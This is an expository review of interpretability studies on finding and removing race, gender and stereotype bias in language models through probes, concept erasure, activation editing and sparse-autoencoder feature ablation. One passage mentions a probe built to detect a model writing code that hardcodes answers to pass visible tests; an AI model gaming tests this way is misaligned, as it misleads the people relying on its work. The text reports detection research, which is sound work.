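*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that this kind of side effect is hard to avoid. It finds that even in a case designed to make a probe learn only the intended concept, the probe still gives some weight to other features, so deleting its direction also removes part of those features.

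This would be a serious problem in studying stereotypes, because a probe trained on StereoSet may partly detect negativity. Deleting its direction could make GPT-2 less likely to write "dirty" about anyone. The stereotype score would fall, but the model might still associate "dirty" with Hispanic people more than with others. Researchers could check for this by measuring how likely GPT-2 is to write the same words about other groups, or by splitting the probe's direction into SAE features to see what it contains.

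*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) replies that experiments had shown such limitations only when the goal was to prevent anyone from fine-tuning a model to use the erased property. But INLP has also had problems when researchers used it to test what a model relies on. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletions hurt performance on the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases. This did not happen with LEACE or with projection along the difference in means.

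The choice of method can change which layer seems to matter. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with the words visible. The greatest effect was at layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17. Since INLP deleted almost half of each 768-dimensional activation, much of the damage at layer 6 may have had nothing to do with part of speech.

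Because LEACE's edits are small, it can also be used to erase a property from every layer, a procedure the paper calls concept scrubbing. The procedure fits and applies an erasure at the first layer, then runs the altered activations through the next layer before fitting an erasure there, because each edit changes what later layers produce. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69. An older method that makes larger edits raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech.

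Scrubbing suits the pathway hypothesis better than a single deletion, because skip connections and later heads could otherwise restore the bias. However, part of speech is a broad property that affects almost every word, and *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower ones. Jiang's tasks are also far from social bias, because each has one correct answer that the network must track, whereas a stereotype is one of many influences on a word's probability. Researchers have used directional edits to reduce race and gender bias in hiring decisions, but this does not show how many directions a stereotype occupies in GPT-2.

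### Necessary and decodable, but not transferable

Even if a model needs a head and a probe can decode the relevant attribute from it, the head might not carry that attribute in a form the model can use elsewhere. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

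Quirke first looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one kind of prompt more than on the others. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers about times by 1.875, but by at most 0.486 for any other kind of prompt. Linear probes could decode information about the task from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activations while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

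The last test copied that head's activations from a prompt about adding times into a prompt about subtracting them. If the head carried an instruction to add, this should have made the addition answer more likely. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the two prompts required the same computation, so the effect was not specific to addition.

All eight heads and groups of heads that passed the earlier tests in Quirke's main comparison failed this one. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and its positive controls worked in different settings from those where transfer failed. The models may carry a transferable signal in other components, or in a form the test could not detect. Quirke also began with heads that mattered to the model's behavior, so these results are weak evidence of how often decodable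 information goes unused.

The corresponding test for bias would copy a head's activations from a sentence about one group into the same sentence about another group. If the head carries a stereotype about the first group, this should make words associated with that group more likely, and should do so more than copying activations from a differently worded sentence about the second group.

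## Editing race and gender directions in hiring decisions

If many components write a race or gender signal into the residual stream, editing the stream itself should reduce bias even where removing a few heads does not. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, editing the stream at every layer of language models that screen job applicants. This removed most of the gap in interview rates between demographic groups.

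### The résumé tests

Karvonen and Marks took 120 real résumés for IT jobs, dropped nine very long ones, and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the candidate should get an interview. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two groups with the same résumés. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a long statement about fair hiring.

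With no other context, these instructions seemed to work, and the average race gap in four open models was at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's text, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to nearly 12 points in favour of Black candidates, and under one of the four instructions it reached 15. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking commercial models to reason before answering largely removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

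Wherever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, so this bias is different from the one StereoSet measures. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text did not change which groups were favoured. The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

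Another test removed the names and added a line placing the candidate in a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, represented Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory represented White ones. The models again favoured the candidates whose college suggested that they were Black, by up to 7.6 points on average. The colleges may also differ in prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole gap.

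### Affine concept editing

The edit Karvonen and Marks used, affine concept editing, moves an activation's projection onto a race or gender direction to a neutral value instead of to zero. At each layer, it has four steps:

1. Run texts about the two groups through the model and average the activations for each group, giving the means r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one mean from the other, divide each coordinate of the result by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the vector to length 1. This gives the direction u.
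3. Project both means onto u and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model processes a résumé, replace each activation v with v' = v − (v·u − b)u.

The division in the second step, which Karvonen and Marks call whitening, gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons.

In a simple example, the stream has only two coordinates, the group means are (53, 42) and (47, 38), and the standard deviations are 10 and 5. The means differ by (6, 4). Dividing by the standard deviations gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. The means project to 65.4 and 58.6, so the midpoint is 62. An activation of (55, 45) projects to 69, which is 7 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (50.8, 39.4).

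Plain directional ablation would subtract the whole 69 and leave (13.6, −10.2), with the second coordinate about ten standard deviations below its usual value. In preliminary tests, Gemma-2 27B and Mistral tolerated plain ablation, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the reason.

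They estimated the directions from short, artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, then applied them to the real résumés. They edited the race and gender directions together, at every token and layer.

After the edit in this example, both group means project to 62 along u, but the means themselves, (50.96, 39.28) and (49.04, 40.72), still differ because whitening turned u away from the line between them. Linear erasure requires equal means, so a new linear probe could still tell these groups apart. Karvonen and Marks did not refit a probe after the edit, so their results show the edit's effect on decisions but not whether race and gender had become unreadable.

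### What the edit did to four models

The table gives the average race gap over the four instructions, before and after the edit, calculated from the interview rates that Karvonen and Marks report. Positive numbers favour Black candidates. The last column is the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Meta text | Meta text, college as the only signal | General Motors text, top 10% only | MMLU loss |
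|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 3.71 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias is typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The largest remaining average they report is 2.4 points, for Mistral's gender gap with Meta's text, down from 6.8.

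These averages make the edit look somewhat more precise than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With Meta's text, Mistral's race gap after the edit was 3.2 points in favour of White candidates under one instruction and 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates under another. Its average across instructions was 0.6 points, but 1.9 points if direction is ignored. Under individual instructions, Gemma-3 12B still had a race gap of 4.5 points in the college test and a gender gap of 5.4 points with Meta's text. The reduction is still large, but the "below 2.5%" figure holds only for the averages.

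In the college test, the edit reduced a gap caused by the word "Howard", even though the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways. An edit that only weakened the model's recognition of particular names should not have had this effect. The two signals must therefore have something in common in the activations, either race itself or something closely associated with it.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the plain setting, the overall rate moved by at most 1.8 points. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute changes in this setting mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot be the full explanation here. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black ones, so moving both groups to a neutral midpoint should have left both rates between those figures. After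 the edit, it accepted 67% of each group, so the edit must also have altered something else that made the model more lenient. Their explanation fits Mistral better, where the rates went from 34% and 46% to about 33% for both groups.

### Does this support the pathway hypothesis?

The result fits one part of D'Souza's hypothesis well. The edit sets the whole projection, not just the part that some heads wrote, and it acts at every layer, as concept scrubbing does. In these models, editing the residual stream along two directions was enough to remove most of the bias in the output.

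Karvonen and Marks did not try to remove the same bias by ablating heads or neurons, so we don't know whether that would have failed in their models, which is the other half of the paradox. They also didn't compare their edit with one at a single layer, or with the same edit along random directions.

The missing single-layer comparison matters because the edit begins at the name. In the first layers, it moves the activations for "Tamika" and "Todd" towards the same neutral value, before later heads have read much from them. The edit could therefore work even if only a few heads carry race from the name to the final answer, in which case removing those heads would work too. Testing whether the signal is spread over many components would require editing single layers, and editing the name and the final position separately.

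Editing random directions would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the stream at every token. The small MMLU losses make general damage an unlikely explanation for Mistral and Gemma-2, but Gemma-3 12B's higher acceptance rate makes it harder to rule out for that model. Editing the gender direction alone would be another good control. If the race gap survived that edit and disappeared only when the race direction was also edited, this would be much stronger evidence that the race direction was specific to race.

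Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, come closer to a direct comparison, although their model, TabPFN, makes predictions from tables instead of text. They measured how much its predicted probabilities changed when a record's race changed, using data on urinary infections in children and on reoffending. Zeroing the output of any one of the 12 layers removed at most 1.6% of this effect, and the 12 reductions add up to no more than about 6%. When they added a multiple of a race direction to the activations at layer 10, the effect of race fell in seven of eight combinations of direction and dataset.

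This looks like the pattern the pathway hypothesis predicts, but their second intervention is harder to interpret than directional ablation. It adds the same vector whichever race the record lists, so the difference between the two versions stays the same at layer 10. The effect of race can shrink only because of how later layers process the shifted activations. The shift may push predictions towards certainty, where the same change in the logit changes the probability less. For example, if changing the race raises a logit from 0 to 1, the probability rises from 50% to 73%. If steering first adds 3 to both logits, the probability rises only from 95% to 98%, although changing the race still raises the logit by 1.

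In the setting with the largest reduction, accuracy also fell by 5.5 points. In the eighth combination, the effect of race increased. Anderson and colleagues did not test random directions, which might also push predictions towards certainty.

### A subspace that works for one prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success than Karvonen and Marks. They asked Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B to make university admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants, each with a few qualifications and a name that suggested their race. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, and its admission rates for White and Black applicants differed by about 15 percentage points. LLaMA favoured Asian applicants most.

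Instructions not to discriminate often increased bias. One raised Gemma's bias in admissions by 45%. Another reduced it to zero, but only because the model then rejected every applicant.

To find where the models represented race, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace by its effect on decisions instead of by how well a probe can read it. Consider applicants A and B. At a chosen layer and token, the method replaces the part of B's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of A's:

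h_B' = (part of h_B outside the subspace) + (part of h_A inside it)

Training adjusts the subspace until the model's decision about applicant B matches the one it would make if B had applicant A's name but kept B's qualifications. On new pairs, the decisions matched 74% to 85% of the time. Race was represented most clearly at the last token of the prompt, in layer 10 of Gemma's 18 for admissions and layer 12 for hiring. By those layers, information about race had moved from the name to the position where the model gives its answer.

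Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over a batch of applicants. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, and LLaMA's bias in admissions by 32%. The subspace that worked best had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072, far more than the two directions per layer that Karvonen and Marks edited.

The subspaces transferred poorly. Gemma's admissions subspace also reduced bias in hiring, but rewording the admissions prompt or stating the applicant's race explicitly could make the method fail. The results for LLaMA were weaker still. One possible reason is that a subspace this large, trained on one set of prompts, can pick up whatever influences the decision in those prompts, including features that don't represent race elsewhere. Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem and estimated their directions from artificial scenarios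 partly to test whether the directions would transfer.

Editing every layer may not explain their better results, because the two studies also used models of different sizes and found their directions in different ways. The studies' measures of bias aren't comparable either. For each set of qualifications, Nguyen and Tan record the decision for each of the four races as 1 or 0 and calculate the standard deviation. They average this over all profiles and multiply by 100, so the score runs from 0 to 50, and any difference in decisions between races raises it.

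Karvonen and Marks measure only the net difference between groups. Suppose a model favours Black and Latino applicants on 10 profiles out of 100, favours White and Asian applicants on another 10, and treats everyone alike on the rest. The net gap between Black and White applicants is zero, but Nguyen and Tan's score is 10. An edit that replaced consistent favouritism with random inconsistency would therefore look much less successful by Nguyen and Tan's score than by the net difference, which would make it look perfect.

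### Changing the output without hiding gender

An edit can also change a model's output while leaving the original attribute easy to read. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report a clear case in Llama-2-7B in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They gave the model short biographies and edited its final activation just before the output layer, because later attention to unedited tokens partly undoes edits made in earlier layers. This is also a practical reason to edit every position, as Karvonen and Marks did.

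Simai and colleagues edited a model's activations to make it favour words of the opposite gender, such as "he" after a woman's biography. They then trained new probes on the edited activations to recover the original gender. They compared their own editing method with three simpler ones. Activation addition adds a multiple of a gender direction, mean matching moves one group's average to the other's, and MiMiC also matches the groups' covariances.

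| Edit | New probe recovers the original gender | Model favours the opposite gender's words | Profession probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | not reported | 56.2% |
| Activation addition | 99.3% | 92.6% | 56.2% |
| Mean matching | 93.8% | 81.4% | 56.2% |
| MiMiC | 89.1% | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| Simai and colleagues' method | 63.3% | 99.2% | 49.5% |

After activation addition, the model favoured the opposite gender's words in 92.6% of cases, yet a new probe identified the original gender 99.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% on untouched activations.

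The edit probably caused the increase. Adding the same vector to every activation would not make the genders easier to separate, so the shift must have depended on the original gender. Suppose women's activations lie at 1 along some direction and men's at −1. Subtracting 4 from the women's and adding 4 to the men's moves them to −3 and 3 respectively. The output layer now treats the women as men and the men as women. But the distance between the groups has grown from 2 to 6, so a new probe can tell them apart more easily, provided it learns that the sides have swapped.

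Their own method separates the two goals better. An encoder compresses the activation into a code, and training penalises any statistical dependence, linear or nonlinear, between the code and gender. A decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and whichever gender the researcher supplies. In GPT-2, nonlinear probes recovered gender from the code only about 58% of the time, against 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. However, rebuilding the activation at every step of text generation degraded the text, and the method also removed some information about profession.

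The same mismatch appeared with toxic language in Qwen2.5-7B. Activation addition roughly halved the toxicity of the generated text, from 0.163 to 0.076 on a classifier's scale. In a related test of edited activations, new probes distinguished originally toxic prompts from the others with 100% accuracy, up from 86.8% without the edit.

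## Sparse autoencoder features: the ones a probe reads and the ones the model uses

D'Souza chose which coordinates to zero by how useful they were to a probe. If the probe and the model use different parts of the activations, the ablation could leave the model's bias intact even without self-repair or a parallel pathway. Researchers can test this explanation with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They can rank the features once by how much a probe relies on them and once by how much they affect the model's output, then ablate the top features from each ranking and compare the results.

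### Two ways to rank a feature

An SAE approximates an activation h as a sum of feature directions d, each multiplied by the feature's activation f. Leaving out a constant,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

A linear probe's score is the dot product of h with its weights w, so the score splits in the same way:

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + fₖ(w·dₖ)

w·dᵢ measures how closely feature i lines up with the probe, while fᵢ(w·dᵢ), the feature's activation times that alignment, is what the feature adds to the probe's score on a given input. A feature with w·d = 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09. One with w·d = 0.3 and an activation of 4 adds 1.2, so the less aligned feature affects the score far more.

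To rank features by their effect on the model, researchers can use gradients. For a true-or-false question, let M be the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The gradient ∂M/∂fᵢ is the rate at which M changes as feature i becomes more active. Ablating the feature takes its activation from fᵢ to zero, which changes M by roughly

−fᵢ · ∂M/∂fᵢ

This is only an estimate, because the gradient can change as the feature's activation is reduced to zero. It also implies that ablating a feature with a steep gradient has little effect if the feature was barely active.

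### A truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two rankings in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 20. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly, then had it judge factual statements about topics such as cities and inventors. Their probe, a truth direction from earlier research, separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked the features once by the size of w·dᵢ and once by the average size of the gradient of M. Neither ranking accounted for how active a feature was.

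The rankings had little in common. They shared 7 of their top 50 features and 22 of their top 200, and the overlap averaged about 12% across the sizes tested. Those counts are well above the 0.15 and 2.44 shared features expected by chance, but the rank correlation was only 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features by subtracting each fᵢdᵢ from the activation and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features near the top of only the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

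The contrast between 27% and 6% probably exaggerates the difference. The paper gives only one figure for probe-only features, and it matches the result for a set of 16, so 13% against 6% is the safer comparison. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, with 28 features in each set. The share of answers flipped peaked at 31% when 96 shared features were removed and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed M the other way.

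A coherence check counted how often the model still answered "True" or "False". It always did, but this shows only that the model kept to the required format. Comparing how much of the activation each set of features made up is a stronger check. The 16 shared features accounted for 5.7% of the activation's length on average, compared with 13.9% for the 16 features most aligned with the probe, so removing the shared features disturbed the activation less, even though it affected the answers more.

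The ablation lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the shared features supply evidence for "True". Part of it arises because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. The ablation changed about 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers, which is a much smaller imbalance than 86 to 4.

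### What changes when activation counts

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a mask to pick out the features that contributed most to the probe's score on real inputs, which brings the activations back in. They ablated 16 features from each selection and repeated the test with five random seeds:

| Selection | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
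| Near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Deleting the mask's 16 features flipped nearly as many answers as deleting the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1%. Only 3 of them were among the 16 features most aligned with the probe. Here, the probe did lead to features that the model uses when the selection also considered how active they were. The gradient ranking did badly on its own, probably in part because it also ignored activation.

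This weakens the case for blaming D'Souza's result on the use of a probe. D'Souza's Shapley values came from the probe's accuracy on real activations, so they resemble the mask more than the alignment ranking. But the truth probe detected something closely tied to the answer Gemma was about to give, while D'Souza's probe may have relied largely on word cues.

Another result from Tiwari and colleagues supports the explanation more directly. They set aside an ordinary logistic regression probe because the features it relied on changed with the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting, but at the strongest, only about 4 of the probe's top 30 features matched those of the unpenalised probe. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore rely on very different features. D'Souza's 400 coordinates came from one choice of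 probe, and a different amount of dropout might have produced a different list.

### Ablating features for race, gender and education

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) ablated SAE features to reduce bias, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. Each of their 523 prompts listed eight names or professions and told the model to write a label after each one. In two tasks, the model assigned a race or gender to names, which tests whether it recognises names common in each group. In two others, it assigned a race or gender to professions, where any consistent pattern reflects a stereotype. In the last task, it assigned a level of education to professions.

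They measured bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the distribution of labels for a profession, P, with a reference distribution, R:

KL = sum over labels c of P(c) · log(P(c) / R(c))

The reference gives every label an equal share for race and gender, but uses United States labour statistics for education. Shan and Mueller's figures correspond to logarithms to base 2, so scores run from 0 to 1 for gender and from 0 to 2 for race. Cooks would have a gender score of 0.19 if the model labelled them male three-quarters of the time, and 1 if it always did.

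Shan and Mueller selected the top 100 features per layer in two main ways. Attribution estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the log-probability of the label. It averages the gradient as the feature goes from zero to its normal activation, then multiplies by that activation. Correlation picks features whose activations rise or fall with the label, so it works like a very simple probe. They also tried the features that appeared on both lists. They zeroed each set while the model processed the name or profession.

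| Task used to select features | Selection | Profession bias, before → after | Change | Accuracy on names, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Attribution | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| Race of names | Correlation | 0.910 → 1.125 | +24% | 94.9% → 95.2% |
| Race of names | Both lists | 0.910 → 1.784 | +96% | 94.9% → 95.1% |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 0.910 → 0.700 | −23% | 94.9% → 94.3% |
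| Race of professions | Correlation | 0.910 → 1.011 | +11% | 94.9% → 81.1% |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 0.686 → 0.656 | −4% | 87.3% → 87.5% |
| Education for professions | Attribution | 1.692 → 2.969 | +75% | not applicable |
| Education for professions | Correlation | 1.692 → 1.172 | −31% | not applicable |

For race, removing the features selected by attribution reduced bias, while removing those selected by correlation increased it, as we would expect if decodable features and influential ones differ. But the effect of attribution varied by occupation. The score fell by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers, but rose by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters.

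The features on both lists nearly doubled the race score, to 1.784 out of a possible 2, meaning the model gave most professions almost the same race every time. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, features near the top of both rankings were among the most effective at changing the output. The overlapping features had a strong effect here too, but they increased bias. Knowing that a feature influences the output is therefore not enough to predict whether removing it will reduce bias.

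The gender result is weaker than the average makes it look, because three of the 41 professions account for nearly the whole average reduction. The scores for cook, CEO and supervisor fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54, while the scores for most professions did not change.

For education, ablating the features chosen by attribution made the results much worse because the model defaulted to one answer. For example, it had assigned counsellors a master's degree 75% of the time and a bachelor's degree 25% of the time. After the ablation, it assigned them a bachelor's degree 86% of the time and high school for the rest. Ablating the features chosen by correlation brought the average closer to the labour statistics, but not every change looks like an improvement. The model had always assigned lawyers a doctorate and now did so only 43% of the time, although American lawyers normally need a professional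 doctorate.

### How specific were the features?

Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms behind stereotypes are separate from those that recognise demographic groups. The high accuracy on names supports this, since general damage should also have impaired that task. But they did not test random features, and several results suggest that the ablated features were not specific to bias.

The features that attribution selected for education reduced the gender score to 0.619, lower than the features selected for gender did. Shan and Mueller describe influential features that respond to dates, numbers, computer code and technical language. They suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. A simpler possibility is that these features help the model follow the rigid list format of the prompts.

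The effects of ablation depended on the prompt format. When the prompts asked for the label before the word instead of after it, every race ablation increased race bias and reduced accuracy on names. In the original format, attribution ablations also raised the perplexity of the model's output by 30% on average, meaning that another language model, GPT-2 Large, predicted the text less accurately. For features selected on the gender of professions, the increase was 70.5%.

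The KL score could also fall because the model is damaged, since a model that assigned races and genders at random would score close to zero. A random control would show how much of the reduction comes from damage.

Shan and Mueller also tested the gender features on Winogender, a set of sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. Attribution ablation raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6% on the 240 sentences where the pronoun goes against the occupation's stereotype, and from 78.5% to 81.4% overall. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond word lists. But ablating the other selections of features raised accuracy on the 240 sentences almost as much, to between 78.3% and 78.9%, so how the features were chosen made little difference on this test.

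### Would features work better than neurons?

D'Souza predicted that suppressing features from an SAE trained on feed-forward activations would affect the output much more than ablating neurons did, while preserving the model's general performance. The 34% reduction in race bias seems to support the prediction of a larger effect, since D'Souza's own ablation removed only about 2% of GPT-2's average excess and 7% of Llama's. But the 6% reduction in gender bias is no larger than the 7% reduction in Llama, and the rise in perplexity counts against the prediction that general performance would be preserved.

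The two studies also differ in several ways. Shan and Mueller used a much larger model and a different measure of bias. They worked on the residual stream instead of feed-forward activations, and zeroed 100 features per layer, or thousands across the model. Most importantly, they selected their best-performing race features by estimated effect on the output rather than usefulness to a probe.

How neurons or features are selected may matter more than which of the two is used. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses attribution to select ordinary neurons and reports that intervening on them improved both the stereotype score and the language modelling score on StereoSet in most cases. On the WinoBias benchmark, intervening on randomly selected neurons did not reduce bias. A fair test of D'Souza's prediction would select neurons and SAE features by the same method and compare ablations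 that remove the same share of the activation.

Ablating even a single feature chosen by a probe can have a large effect on some tasks. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, trained a linear probe on SAE features to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient was Black or White. They then ablated the feature with the largest weight and asked Gemma-2 models to invent patients with particular conditions. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the share of invented cocaine-abuse patients who were Black fell from 88% to 46%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the share for uterine fibroids fell from 99% to 73%.

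Ahsan and Wallace chose conditions that strongly activated the feature, and each patient's race appeared explicitly in the model's output, so these were favourable tests for ablation. When the models assessed risks from real patients' notes, ablation did not reliably reduce bias. The feature was also less specific than D'Souza hoped SAE features would be. It responded to the words "Black" and "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

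### Neurons aligned with race

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) applied the alignment ranking to ordinary feed-forward neurons. They trained linear probes for race and ethnicity in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the same direction as a probe's weights, and kept those that promoted words associated with a racial or ethnic group. Some of these neurons promoted explicit labels such as "Asian", while others promoted countries, languages or surnames.

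To test whether these neurons mattered, Hu and colleagues asked the models to infer patients' race from sentences in clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen2.5-7B made the same mistake 27 times, and Mistral-7B labelled 16 White patients as Black. Hu and colleagues then made the relevant neurons' activations strongly negative by multiplying positive ones by −5 and negative ones by 5.

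Changing the neurons linked to explicit race words removed the original wrong label from all the misclassified cases in all three models. Qwen then labelled all of these patients correctly, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. Changing the neurons linked to countries and languages left some of the original errors in place. Stronger interventions also caused new problems. With a factor of 20, 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable, while Mistral increasingly labelled White patients as Asian.

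These results show that the neurons can change the answer, but not that they caused the mistakes. In Llama, the neurons linked to the word "Asian" had an average activation of −0.59 on the White patients it labelled as Asian. On average, they were already working against that label, and the intervention strengthened this effect. Since the neurons are close to the output and directly promote the word, the intervention may only make the model less likely to output "Asian". Applying it to Asian patients the model had labelled correctly would test this. If the model then mislabelled them, the intervention would have suppressed the word without correcting how the model infers race.

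### Why an SAE ablation can be incomplete

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. Adding the part it misses, ε, to the earlier sum gives

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ + constant + ε

A probe with weights w reads the whole activation h, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error ε, which adds w·ε to the probe's output. Later layers of the model can read this error too. Subtracting features from h does not change ε, so even ablating every relevant feature might not remove the attribute.

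Tiwari and colleagues found an extreme case with a second probe, which detects code that passes its visible tests by hardcoding the answers. In Qwen3-8B, only 26% of the probe's margin came from the SAE's reconstruction, and the rest came from the reconstruction error. Ablating 50 features that mattered to the probe flipped 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the real activations. Testing only the reconstruction would have greatly overstated the ablation's effect.

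Ahsan and Wallace replaced the original activation with one rebuilt from the remaining features, which removed the reconstruction error. Losing whatever information the error contained may itself change the model's behaviour, so the right baseline is the model running on the full reconstruction, with no feature ablated.

A concept can also be split across many features. A small SAE might have one feature for Hispanic people, while a larger one has separate features for Mexico, the Spanish language and common surnames. Ablating a few of these features, like ablating a few heads, directly removes only their share of the projection onto a bias direction. A larger SAE usually has a smaller reconstruction error, but it may split concepts further.

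*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a possible example from mortgage decisions. Steering a model's activations showed that information about race could influence its decisions. But a search for SAE features that varied with race, after accounting for credit score, income and similar factors, found none that were clearly about race. The paper suggests that the information may be spread over many features, although the SAE had only about 16,000 features and may have missed it.

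Training a new probe on the complete activation, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error, could detect information left behind in either way. Tiwari and colleagues measured how ablation changed the original probe's score but did not train a new one, and Shan and Mueller measured only the model's output. Their experiments show which features change behaviour when ablated, but not how much information about truth, race or gender remained.

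## Studies in which removing a few heads or neurons changes bias

Researchers have sometimes changed a model's bias by intervening on only a few heads or neurons. One of these models is GPT-2 Small, where D'Souza's ablation had almost no effect. The ablation paradox is therefore not evidence that bias in general has no location. But some of these studies lack a random control, and in others the intervention changed more than bias.

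### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, treated heads and neurons as mediators, meaning intermediate steps through which a change in the input reaches the output. To test a neuron, they ran GPT-2 on "The nurse said that" and on "The man said that", then copied the neuron's activation from the second run into the first. They measured bias as the probability of the anti-stereotyped word divided by that of the stereotyped one, here P(he)/P(she). The neuron's effect is

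effect = (ratio after the swap / ratio before the swap) − 1

"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" measures bias as the probability of a continuation that goes against a gender stereotype, divided by the probability of one that fits it. The effect of an intervention is the proportional change in this ratio, so a rise from 0.25 to 0.26 is an effect of 0.04. To test neurons, the study used prompts that combined 17 templates with 169 professions. To test heads, it swapped attention weights, which determine how much a head draws on each word, between sentences that differ in one pronoun. One such sentence begins "The technician told the customer that she", and the model can continue with "could pay with cash" or "had completed the repair". The paper concludes that a small part of the network produces most of the gender bias effect.

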